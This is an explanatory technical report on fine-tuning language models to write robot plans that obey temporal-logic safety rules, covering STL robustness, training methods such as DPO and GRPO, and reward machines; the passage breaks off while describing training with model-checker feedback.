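# Fine-tuning language models with temporal logic and reward machines for safe robot planning

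## What it means to fine-tune a language model for safe robot planning

Fine-tuning a language model for safe robot planning means training an existing model further on hundreds or thousands of planning problems, so that the plans it writes obey explicit safety rules. A plan is a finite sequence of discrete actions for a robot, such as "pick up block A" or "move one cell north". The rules are formulas of temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must always, never or eventually hold. A program can check whether a plan satisfies these formulas, and developers can use the results to train the model.

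A small navigation task from *SafeNet*, by Wang, Fan and colleagues, illustrates the problem. A robot moves on a grid whose coordinates run from 0 to 3, one cell at a time and never diagonally. It must stay on the grid and avoid the obstacle at (2,1). It must also be at the goal cell (0,1) at some step between 8 and 10, but at no step before 8.

Suppose the robot starts at (3,1). The straight route west runs through the obstacle. The shortest collision-free path, which most navigation software would return, goes through (3,2), (2,2), (1,2) and (0,2) and reaches the goal at step 5, which is too early. A correct answer takes the same path but waits at (0,2) until step 7 and enters the goal at step 8.

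The language model receives all of this as text. The prompt that Wang and colleagues print for a related block-stacking task contains the list of blocks, the rules as formulas, a key to the logical symbols, advice on how to proceed, one solved example and an instruction to output only the answer. For the grid task, the model returns a list of cells. This list is strictly a trajectory, the sequence of states that a plan passes through, but on a grid each determines the other. A separate program, the checker, then classifies the answer as safe, unsafe (a legal path that breaks a rule) or invalid (an illegal move or an unreadable format).

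*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different notation for the same kind of exchange. It describes tasks in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and states the safety rules in PDDL3, an extension that adds constraints on the whole plan. One rule forbids placing any block on top of a fragile one. The model returns one action per line.

### Rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a robot's behaviour as a sequence of steps and records at each step which facts are true, for example "the robot is in the goal cell". It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

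- *Always p*: the fact p holds at this step and every later one.
- *Eventually p*: p holds at this step or some later one.
- *Next p*: p holds at the following step.
- *p until q*: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.

"Never p" is simply "always not p". With □ for always, ◇ for eventually and ¬ for not, the basic safety rule and the basic goal rule of the grid task are

$$\varphi_{\text{safety}} = \Box\,\neg\,\text{obstacle}, \qquad \varphi_{\text{goal}} = \Diamond\,\text{goal}.$$

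*Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Sun and Shoukry, 2022) joins a safety requirement and a goal requirement with "and" to form a reach-avoid specification. A trajectory of states x₀, x₁, …, x_H meets the safety requirement if every state lies outside every obstacle. It meets the goal, or "liveness", requirement if at least one state lies in the goal region.

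A single bad step breaks a "never" rule, and nothing the robot does afterwards can repair it. An "eventually" rule without a deadline cannot be declared broken while the robot is still running, because the robot may still reach the goal. If the rule has a deadline, a checker can declare failure once the time has passed. Neither kind of rule is enough alone. For example, a robot that never moves from a harmless starting cell satisfies every collision rule but does not reach its goal.

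Plain LTL has no convenient way to write "between steps 8 and 10". Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches time windows to the operators and works on real-valued signals such as positions. The whole grid task then fits on one line:

$$\Box(\text{inside} \wedge \neg\text{obstacle}) \;\wedge\; \Diamond_{[8,10]}\,\text{goal} \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,7]}\,\neg\text{goal}.$$

STL also assigns each trajectory a number, its robustness, which is positive for satisfaction and negative for violation.

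### Why pre-trained models fail, and why researchers use them anyway

Wang and colleagues tested five open models from the Mistral and Llama families on 512 small maps without fine-tuning them. The safe rate, the share of test problems for which the plan is valid and meets every rule, ranged from 0.78% to 7.23%. Mistral-7B produced 6 safe answers, 267 unsafe ones and 239 invalid ones, so teaching the model the output format would have fixed only some of the failures.

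The likely reason is how these models generate text. Pre-training teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the ones before it. Fan and colleagues point out that such a model generates a plan as a sequence and does not inherently simulate how each action changes the state of the world. Nothing forces it to track where the robot is after six moves, or to compare the step count with a time window. In their tests on four planning domains, two models that had not been fine-tuned succeeded on 0 to 2% of problems. Most of the failures were unreadable output or actions whose preconditions did not hold, such as lifting a block that has another on top of it. Many plans failed before any safety rule could apply, so a low count of safety violations in a model without fine-tuning does not show that it plans safely.

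These are small models, and the largest ones do far better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested general models on 360 new planning tasks, asking for any valid plan that reaches the goal. GPT-3.5 solved none, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible action sequences, solved 234. The fine-tuning work mostly concerns models small enough for a laboratory to train and run itself.

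Classical planners can take the rules into account directly, but language models accept more flexible input. Fan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on PDDL3 descriptions alone and then rephrased the test problems. Average success was 95.5% with PDDL3, 92.5% with JSON and 84.0% with plain English. The drop for English is considerable, but a classical planner cannot take English as input at all. A language model can also cover more tasks. The same network handled all four domains, whereas a policy trained by conventional reinforcement learning typically covers a single task.

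The third and weakest argument is speed. Search time can grow exponentially with the size of a problem. On problems that Fan and colleagues chose to be hard, two classical planners with a 300-second limit solved between 14.6% and 64.6%, depending on planner and domain, while GPT-5.2 solved all of them in about 102 seconds each. They used this large commercial model because the problems exceeded the capacity of the fine-tuned models. Corrêa and colleagues stress, however, that their classical planners typically finish within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. Any speed advantage for language models is limited to problems too large for search to handle.

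### The training methods

Below, x is a prompt, y is an answer (here a plan), and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to y given x. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over the training examples.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce good answers. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)],$$

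where D is a set of prompts paired with correct plans. The loss falls as the model gives those plans more probability. The method is good at teaching format and the basic behaviour of a domain. Its drawback is that the model only encounters correct plans, so a nearly right plan that clips an obstacle never appears as an example of what to avoid.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** supplies that contrast. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for pairs of answers that human readers had compared; in robot planning a checker can do the comparing. For a better plan y⁺ and a worse plan y⁻, the loss is

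$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here D is the set of compared pairs, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Each update raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

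**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers during training and a reward scores them. *DeepSeekMath (2024)* introduced it for mathematics problems. For each prompt the model samples a group of G answers y₁, …, y_G, which receive rewards r₁, …, r_G, and training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right],$$

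$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}, \qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

The advantage A_i measures how far answer i scored above or below its group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation. Answer i is |y_i| tokens long, y_{i,t} is its token at position t, and y_{i,<t} are the tokens before that position. The ratio ρ compares the token's probability under the current model with its probability under π_old, the version that produced the samples. The clip function limits ρ to within ε of 1, which removes the incentive for large changes in that probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, weighted by β, measures how far the model has drifted from the reference.

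Suppose eight sampled plans include two safe ones with reward 1 and six unsafe ones with reward 0. The safe plans then have an advantage of about +1.73 and the unsafe ones about −0.58. If all eight fail with the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model whose plans are safe 1% of the time would produce at least one safe plan in only about 8% of groups of eight, so it helps to run SFT first.

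Many users simplify the formula. Fan and colleagues subtract the group average but omit the division, the clipping and the drift penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO (2026)*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, keeps the clipping, drops the drift penalty and takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier.

**Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** concerns which numbers the training changes, and it works with any of the objectives above. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns, and add a correction made of two thin matrices:

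$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k},\; r \ll \min(d,k).$$

Training adjusts only A and B. For the supervised case Hu and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\Theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_{\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi(\Theta)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where p is the model's probability for the next token, Φ₀ stands for all the frozen weights, Θ for the entries of the thin matrices and ΔΦ(Θ) for the correction they produce. With d = k = 4096 and rank r = 16, the correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Afterwards developers can add BA into W₀, and the fine-tuned model runs as fast as the old one.

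### Success rates and formal guarantees

All of these methods change how likely a safe plan is, whereas a formal guarantee is a proof that every behaviour covered by stated assumptions meets the specification.

The mathematics of DPO makes the gap visible. Rafailov and colleagues derive their loss from the problem of earning a high reward r(x,y) without straying far from the reference model, and that problem has an exact solution, π*. For any two plans y⁺ and y⁻ that the reference model can write, the solution fixes the odds between them:

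$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}=e^{\,[r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)]/\beta}\;\cdot\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Training thus multiplies the old odds by an exponential of the difference in reward. If rewards are finite, this factor is never zero or infinite, so every plan that was possible before training remains possible after it, even if the training succeeds perfectly. Suppose β = 0.2, as Wang and colleagues chose for DPO, safe plans earn a reward 1 higher than unsafe ones, and the model initially writes each kind half the time. Training then multiplies the odds of a safe plan by e^(1/0.2) = e⁵, or about 148, and the model still writes an unsafe plan about once in 150 attempts.

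Developers can make a model deterministic by always taking its most probable next token. The model then gives the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, but that answer may be wrong on a new map, and a test set covers only some of the possible maps. After fine-tuning, the best model of Wang and colleagues had a safe rate of 90.63% on small maps, or 48 failures in 512. Even a perfect test score doesn't rule out failures. One of Fan and colleagues' models solved all 50 test problems in one domain, but if those problems are a fair random sample, its true failure rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

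Guaranteeing safety requires a different construction, such as the one Sun and Shoukry use for a neural planner that is not a language model. They train a library of small networks and correct the weights so that each network stays within a chosen family of simple functions. When the robot's task becomes known, they build a finite model of the robot's possible movements and use it to decide which network acts where. Their theorems cover workspaces and formulas that were absent from training, provided that their description of the robot's motion and its errors is right. They say that training alone, whether by shaped rewards or constrained optimisation, gives no provable guarantee of safety. Fan and colleagues likewise claim guaranteed safety for their model only in combination with an outside verification system.

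### Where the logic can enter

A temporal-logic formula can do its work at six points between the collection of training data and the movement of the robot.

| Point of entry | What happens there | Is the formula active when the robot plans or acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A checker selects or ranks example plans | No |
| Reward | A checker scores the plans that the model writes during training | No |
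| Loss | A differentiable form of the rule adds a penalty to the training error | No |
| Network input | The network takes an encoded formula as an input | Yes, as information |
| Generation | A filter removes tokens or actions that would break a rule | Yes, as a restriction |
| Execution | A monitor compares the robot's state with the rules and halts or corrects it | Yes, as a restriction |

Designs often combine several of these points. The grid prompt, for instance, already contains the rules as text, although *SafeNet* relies mainly on the training data and the preference pairs. *STeP (2026)* cites two recent systems that supply temporal logic to the network more directly. Logic-VLA adapts a model that maps images and instructions to robot actions, and Vision-TL-Action generates trajectories from camera images and a representation of the formula. Only a restriction at generation or execution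 can block an unsafe action, and it can do so only as reliably as its world model (the formal description of the environment and the effects of actions) matches reality.

Papers in this area often call their systems "neural-symbolic" or "neurosymbolic", meaning that they combine a trained network with explicit rules or logic. The label covers very different designs. Wang and colleagues distinguish five classes and place *SafeNet* in one where symbolic rules guide a network's learning. After training, *SafeNet* is an ordinary language model with adjusted weights and contains no rules that anyone could inspect or enforce. In Sun and Shoukry's planner, the symbolic part is a finite model of the robot's movements. The planner still uses this model while the robot runs, to keep track of progress through the task, and their correctness proofs depend on it.

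## Scoring a trajectory with temporal logic and reward machines

Signal temporal logic scores a trajectory by its robustness, which rises with the margin by which the trajectory meets the specification and falls with the size of a violation. This score can rank two unsafe plans, which a checker that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot do. Many tasks also have stages, and a reward machine records which stages the robot completed and at which step it went wrong. A single score for the finished trajectory does not include this information.

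### The rules of robustness

In the version of STL that Wang and colleagues use, the smallest formulas compare a measured quantity μ, such as the x-coordinate, with a constant c. Larger formulas join smaller ones with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), or apply one of three operators that carry a time window: ◇_[a,b], □_[a,b] and 𝒰_[a,b].

The window [a,b] is counted from step t, where evaluation starts, and 𝒰 means "until". Many papers write F ("finally") for ◇ and G ("globally") for □.

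The robustness ρ(φ, S, t) of a formula φ on a trajectory S at step t follows from the robustness of its parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu>c,\,S,\,t) &= \mu(S[t])-c, \qquad \rho(\mu<c,\,S,\,t) = c-\mu(S[t]),\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\,S,\,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,\,S,\,t),\\
\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\,S,\,t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,S,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,S,t)\big),\\
\rho(\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2,\,S,\,t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1,S,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,S,t)\big),\\
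\rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,S,\,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,S,t'),\\
\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,S,\,t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,S,t').
\end{aligned}$$

The score of a comparison is the distance between the quantity and the threshold, with a minus sign if the quantity is on the wrong side. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" amounts to an "and" over every step in the window and "eventually" to an "or", hence the minimum and the maximum. Wang and colleagues include "until" in their grammar but give no rule for its score. The usual rule is

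$$\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,\,S,\,t)=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,S,t'),\;\min_{t''\in[t,\,t')}\rho(\varphi_1,S,t'')\Big).$$

### One trajectory on the grid

The grid task of Wang and colleagues shows how their rules work and where they cause problems. The calculation below is this report's own and uses their rules to score the task's correct answer, in which the robot takes the detour, waits next to the goal, enters it at step 8 and stays there until step 10.

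The task formula describes the obstacle as "x = 2 and y = 1", but the rules cover only "greater than" and "less than". One fix is to write x = 2 as two inequalities, x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 2, which score x − 2 and 2 − x. The lower of these scores is −|x − 2|, which is 0 when x is exactly 2 and negative everywhere else. For a cell (p,q), the statement "the robot is in the cell" then scores −d, where d is the larger of |x − p| and |y − q|, and its negation scores d.

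| Steps | Cell | Inside the grid | Not on the obstacle | At the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3,1) | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | (3,2) | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | (2,2) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | (1,2) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4–7 | (0,2) | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 8–10 | (0,1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each clause of the specification now takes a minimum or a maximum down a column:

- Always inside the grid: the minimum of the third column is 0, because the robot travels along the edge.
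- Never on the obstacle: the minimum of the fourth column is 1.
- At the goal at some step from 8 to 10: the maximum of the last column over those steps is 0.
- Not at the goal from step 0 to step 7: flipping the signs in the last column gives 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a minimum of 1.

The clauses are joined by "and", so the robustness of the whole trajectory is the minimum of 0, 1, 0 and 1, which is 0.

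Suppose the robot instead drives straight west through the obstacle, waits at (1,1) and enters the goal at step 8. At step 1 it is on the obstacle, so "not on the obstacle" scores 0. The other clauses score 0, 0 and 1, so this trajectory also has a robustness of exactly 0. Wang and colleagues count a score of 0 or more as satisfaction, so this trajectory passes despite the collision. Counting only positive scores as satisfaction would reject it, but would also reject the correct trajectory. *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) links positive values to satisfaction and negative values to violation, which leaves 0 undecided.

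The cause is negation, which flips the sign of a score and so leaves 0 unchanged. Standing on the goal cell should satisfy "at the goal", and standing on the obstacle cell should violate "not on the obstacle", but both score 0. Wang and colleagues' checker may well avoid the problem, since it could handle equality separately, but anyone who implements the printed rules with the two-inequality encoding will run into it.

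A small change to the encoding fixes this. Each cell becomes a box that extends half a cell in every direction, so the obstacle covers 1.5 < x < 2.5 and 0.5 < y < 1.5, and the grid covers −0.5 to 3.5 on both axes. "In the cell" now scores 0.5 − d and "not in the cell" scores d − 0.5. Since d is always a whole number on a grid, these scores fall halfway between two whole numbers and can never be 0, and the same holds for the margins to the edge of the grid. Minimum, maximum and change of sign preserve this property, so every trajectory gets a clearly positive or negative score.

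| Trajectory | Inside | No obstacle | Goal at steps 8–10 | No early goal | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, wait, enter the goal at step 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Through the obstacle, wait, enter at step 8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Through the obstacle, enter at step 3 and stay | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stay at (3,1) throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

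The scores now have the right signs, but their sizes can still mislead. The second and third trajectories have the same score, although the second breaks one rule and the third breaks two, because the minimum depends only on the worst clause. The robot that never moves gets the lowest score. It harms nothing, but it ends three cells from the goal, and robustness measures distance in cells rather than the seriousness of the violation. A developer who trains on raw robustness would therefore teach the model that a collision is better than standing still. To avoid this, the developer has to rescale the clauses or add a separate penalty for safety violations.

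### Reward machines in the strict sense

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed the reward machine, a finite-state machine that describes a reward function and exposes its structure to the learning algorithm. A programmer usually has to write the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide it from the learner.

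The machine works with a set 𝒫 of events, such as "the robot is at the tool rack". A labelling function L takes each move of the robot, from state s through action a to state s′, and returns the set of events that are true at that move. This function does the job of grounding. In the simple form that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define in *Reward Machines*, the machine itself is a tuple

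$$\mathcal{R}=\langle U,\,u_0,\,F,\,\delta_u,\,\delta_r\rangle,$$

with the following parts:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, in which the task is over.
- δ_u : U × 2^𝒫 → U ∪ F gives the next machine state for each current state and set of events.
- δ_r : U × 2^𝒫 → ℝ gives the reward for that step.

In its general form, a reward machine outputs a reward function at each step instead of a number, so the reward can depend on details of the move that the events do not include.

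Suppose a workshop robot must fetch a tool, then a part, and never enter a hot zone. The reward machine for this task needs four states. The robot has nothing in u₀ and has the tool in u₁, and the terminal states are "done" and "failed".

| Current state | Events at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | hot | failed | −1 |
| u₀ | tool, not hot | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
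| u₁ | hot | failed | −1 |
| u₁ | part, not hot | done | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

In the first run, the robot goes to the tool rack, back into the corridor and then to the part shelf. The labels are {tool}, { } and {part}. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁, stays there for one step and then moves to "done", with rewards 0, 0 and 1.

In a second run, the robot goes from the corridor to the part shelf, returns to the corridor, fetches the tool and enters the hot zone. The labels are {part}, { }, {tool} and {hot}. The machine stays in u₀ for two steps because the part counts only after the tool. It then moves to u₁ and to "failed". The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1.

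The penalty of −1 is a design choice. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations, and breaking a decoration ends the task with a reward of 0. The robot then loses only the reward it could still have earned, so it loses nothing if it cannot reach the office.

### Why the machine's state restores the Markov property

Both runs contain the same move from the corridor to the part shelf, but it has a reward of 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. If the environment's state records only the robot's position, no function of the current state, the action and the next state can produce both rewards. Such a reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on earlier history. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that rewards are Markovian.

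In an example from *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), an agent must visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order, and it receives a picture of the grid at each step. The picture shows whether the agent is standing on an item now, but not which items it has already visited. A reward machine for this task needs eight states, one for each possible set of visited items.

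Adding the machine's state u to the environment's state s solves the problem. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a new decision process over the pairs (s,u). As long as the task is not over, its transition probabilities are

$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle\mid\langle s,u\rangle,a)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } u'=\delta_u(u,L(s,a,s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The environment's transitions are unchanged, and the machine updates its state by a fixed rule. The reward, δ_r(u, L(s,a,s′)), depends only on the current pair (s, u), the action and the next environment state. In the workshop, (corridor, u₀) and (corridor, u₁) are now different states, and the same move may earn different rewards in them. Since earlier history has no further effect on the reward, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm applies to the enlarged process.

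All of this assumes that the labels are correct, but labels from real sensors are often wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the learner keep a probability for each machine state instead of a single known state.

### Credit for individual steps

The machine also helps the learner work out which actions led to success. When the robot in the second run reaches the part shelf without the tool, it records the experience "in u₀, reward 0". Because the programmer has supplied the machine, the algorithm can also compute that the same move in u₁ would have earned a reward of 1 and ended the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learner one such experience for every machine state after every real move. A robot that reaches the shelf too early therefore still learns the way there, and can use this once it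 has the tool. They prove that tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated long-run reward for each action in each state, still converges to an optimal policy with these extra experiences, provided that the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

Reward shaping is a second use of the structure. It adds intermediate rewards through a potential Φ, a number for each state:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

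where γ is the discount factor, by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. An addition of this form does not change which policies are optimal. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, compute Φ automatically by treating the machine as a small decision problem of its own.

In their coffee example, with γ = 0.9, shaping gives a robot that already carries the coffee 2 for delivering it (instead of 1) and 0.1 for each step on the way. It also gives the robot 1 for stepping on a decoration, which breaks the rule and earned nothing before. Stepping on a decoration is still no better than never finishing, as was true before shaping, because a robot that carries the coffee around forever collects 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which also adds up to 1. But the shaped reward of a single step is a poor measure of safety on its own, so a training method that looks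 at single steps in isolation could wrongly reinforce breaking the rule.

Camacho and colleagues tested shaping in three simulated environments, with 30 runs per method in each. Shaping clearly sped up learning in the two grid worlds, where the algorithm stored its estimates in a table. It made no difference in the third environment, the only one where a neural network made the estimates, so it may not help language models, which are also neural networks.

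A reward can also combine machine states, which determine the current subgoal, with robustness, which measures progress towards it. Li and colleagues translate the specification into an automaton whose transitions carry conditions on real-valued quantities. At each step they compute the robustness of the conditions for leaving the current automaton state and use the highest value as the reward. If the workshop robot has the tool and must come within 0.1 metres of the shelf, its reward is −3.9 at a distance of 4 metres and −0.9 at 1 metre.

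Li and colleagues use a separate controller for safety rather than relying on this reward. Their automaton has trap states, from which the robot can no longer complete the task. The controller treats the conditions for entering these states as constraints and corrects any action that would violate them. The team used the method to train two robots in simulation, one to prepare hot dogs and the other to serve them, and then ran the trained policies on the real robots.

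### Turning a formula into a machine

Camacho and colleagues describe how to translate LTL formulas into reward machines, so developers do not have to draw the machines by hand. The translation starts from LTL over finite runs, which suits plans because plans end. It first converts the formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine that reads a sequence of labels and accepts or rejects it.

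One way to build the automaton is to let each state stand for the part of the formula that the robot still has to satisfy. With ○ for "next", the workshop rule is

$$\varphi_0=\Box\,\neg\text{hot}\;\wedge\;\Diamond(\text{tool}\wedge\bigcirc\Diamond\,\text{part}).$$

If the first label contains "hot", the formula becomes permanently false. If the label contains "tool" but not "hot", the remaining obligation is □¬hot ∧ ◇part. With any other label, the obligation is still φ₀. Once the robot has reached the part as well, only □¬hot remains. Every further step leads to one of these four formulas, which become the states of the automaton: φ₀, □¬hot ∧ ◇part, □¬hot and "false". Only □¬hot is accepting, since a run that ends there has satisfied the whole rule.

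In the second step, Camacho and colleagues add rewards. They start from a list of pairs (r₁ : φ₁), …, (r_n : φ_n), each with a formula and the reward for satisfying it. The reward machine runs the automata for all n formulas in parallel and, at each step, outputs the sum of the rewards r_k whose automata are in an accepting state. They prove that this machine gives the same reward as the original list on every run.

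Unlike the hand-drawn machine, the compiled one keeps checking for the hot zone after the task is complete. It also outputs the reward again at every step, because each longer run still satisfies the formula. In the office example, Camacho and colleagues prevent this repeated reward by adding a clause that allows the robot, once it has the coffee, to be at the office only at the final step of the run.

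The main drawback is size. If the automata have m₁, …, m_n states, the combined machine can have up to m₁ × … × m_n, so three rules with four states each may need 64. Even a single formula can produce a very large automaton, because in the worst case the number of states grows as a double exponential of the formula's length. Camacho and colleagues note that good translation tools work well in practice. Time windows also add states. A machine for the grid task has to count steps up to 10, so it needs about a dozen states, while the STL formula needs only the subscript [8,10].

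### What a finite machine cannot express

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward machines can express everything that regular expressions and LTL over finite runs can. They can also express some rules that LTL cannot, such as "the gripper is closed at every even-numbered step", with no condition on the other steps. A reward machine can track this rule by switching between an "even" and an "odd" state.

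A reward machine's fixed number of states limits what it can express. A machine with ten states can count to nine, but no finite machine can count visits without an upper bound, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that their machines cannot express such counting. Another example is the task of finding a treasure in a maze and then returning by exactly the same route, as a rescue robot might if that is the only route it knows is safe. The machine would have to store a route of any length.

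*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible, to solve this problem. On the way to the treasure, the machine puts the direction of each move on the stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the direction on top, which the machine then removes. If the robot went up, up and right, the top item is "right", so it must first go left and then down twice. The transition function takes the top stack symbol as an additional input and also outputs the symbols that replace it.

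For plans of limited length, a finite machine could store every possible route in its own state, but this is impractical because ten moves in four directions already allow 4¹⁰ routes, or more than a million. The number of possible inputs grows just as quickly for a policy that receives the full stack. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that receive only the top k symbols. In the maze, the top symbol alone determines the next move on the way back, so k = 1 is enough. They also give a test for whether k is large enough, which requires states that agree in their top k symbols to have the same value and the same best actions.

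A reward machine can use counters instead of a stack. Machines with two or more counters are more expressive than those with one stack, but Varricchione and colleagues show that tasks like retracing a route can make the counters take exponentially many combinations of values, all of which the policy has to distinguish.

### Looser uses of the term

Papers on fine-tuning language models often use "reward machine" for something simpler than the strict definition. *SafeNet* uses it for a program that splits an STL specification at each "and", scores the parts and adds up the scores. *SafeGen-LLM* uses it for a ranking of error categories by severity, which gives a plan a higher score the less serious its error is. Both assign one number to a finished plan and lack the states of a strict reward machine, which change as the plan unfolds.

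Wang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a reward machine with explicit states requires someone to split the specification into states and transitions by hand, which is laborious and hard to scale. This objection is weak for rules in LTL over finite runs, because the method Camacho and colleagues describe translates them automatically. It is stronger for rules about real-valued quantities and long time windows, where computing an STL score is much easier than building a reward machine.

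The sum of STL scores can still cover rules about order, because the program evaluates the complete trajectory and the formula may contain "until" or one "eventually" inside another. However, the sum does not record progress within a clause. If a plan fetches the tool but not the part, the clause ◇(tool ∧ ○◇part) fails, and the program does not report that the plan fetched the tool. The sum does separate plans that break one rule from plans that break two, which plain robustness could not do in the grid example.

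The ladder has a similar weakness. It can distinguish a plan with an impossible action from one that enters the hot zone, but it may give two plans in the same category the same score even if one fails at its first action and the other at its last.

How much this matters depends on the training method. DPO needs only a ranking of complete plans, so one score per plan is enough. In GRPO, all tokens of an answer share one advantage, so if a plan takes eight correct actions and enters the hot zone with the ninth, training lowers the probability of all nine. A strict reward machine would locate the failure at the ninth action, and with shaping it could also give credit for reaching the tool. This helps only if the training algorithm uses the rewards for individual steps instead of adding them up into one score per plan.

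The machine's other benefit, memory, is probably less important for a language model than for a conventional robot policy. The model generates each action with all of its earlier actions in the input, so in principle it can work out whether the robot already has the tool, though it may not do so reliably. Parac and colleagues found that agents with reward machines, even with noisy event labels, did better than an agent whose recurrent network had to learn its own memory of past events. These were small reinforcement learning agents rather than language models, but the result suggests that a model can have access to the history and still fail to keep track of it.

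## Training on plans that a model checker has verified or ranked

A model checker is one program that can rank plans for DPO. It takes a finite description of a system and a temporal-logic formula, and searches all possible runs of the system for one that breaks the formula. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues used a model checker to train a language model for driving tasks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023). Their method, direct preference optimization via automated feedback (DPO-AF), is an early version of a loop that later systems share. The language model writes several answers to the same task, a program checks them against formal rules, and the results become training data.

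The correct actions for "turn right at the traffic light" depend on lights, cars and pedestrians that the vehicle only sees on the way, so the model writes instructions with conditions, which become a controller. The checker has to cover every way the traffic might behave, whereas a path in the grid example is a fixed sequence that it can step through once.

### From written steps to a controller

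Before training starts, people supply a vocabulary, a set of rules and a world model. The driving vocabulary has ten facts, such as "green traffic light", "car from left" and "pedestrian at right", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight. Each answer then goes through four stages:

1. The model writes numbered steps for the task in plain English.
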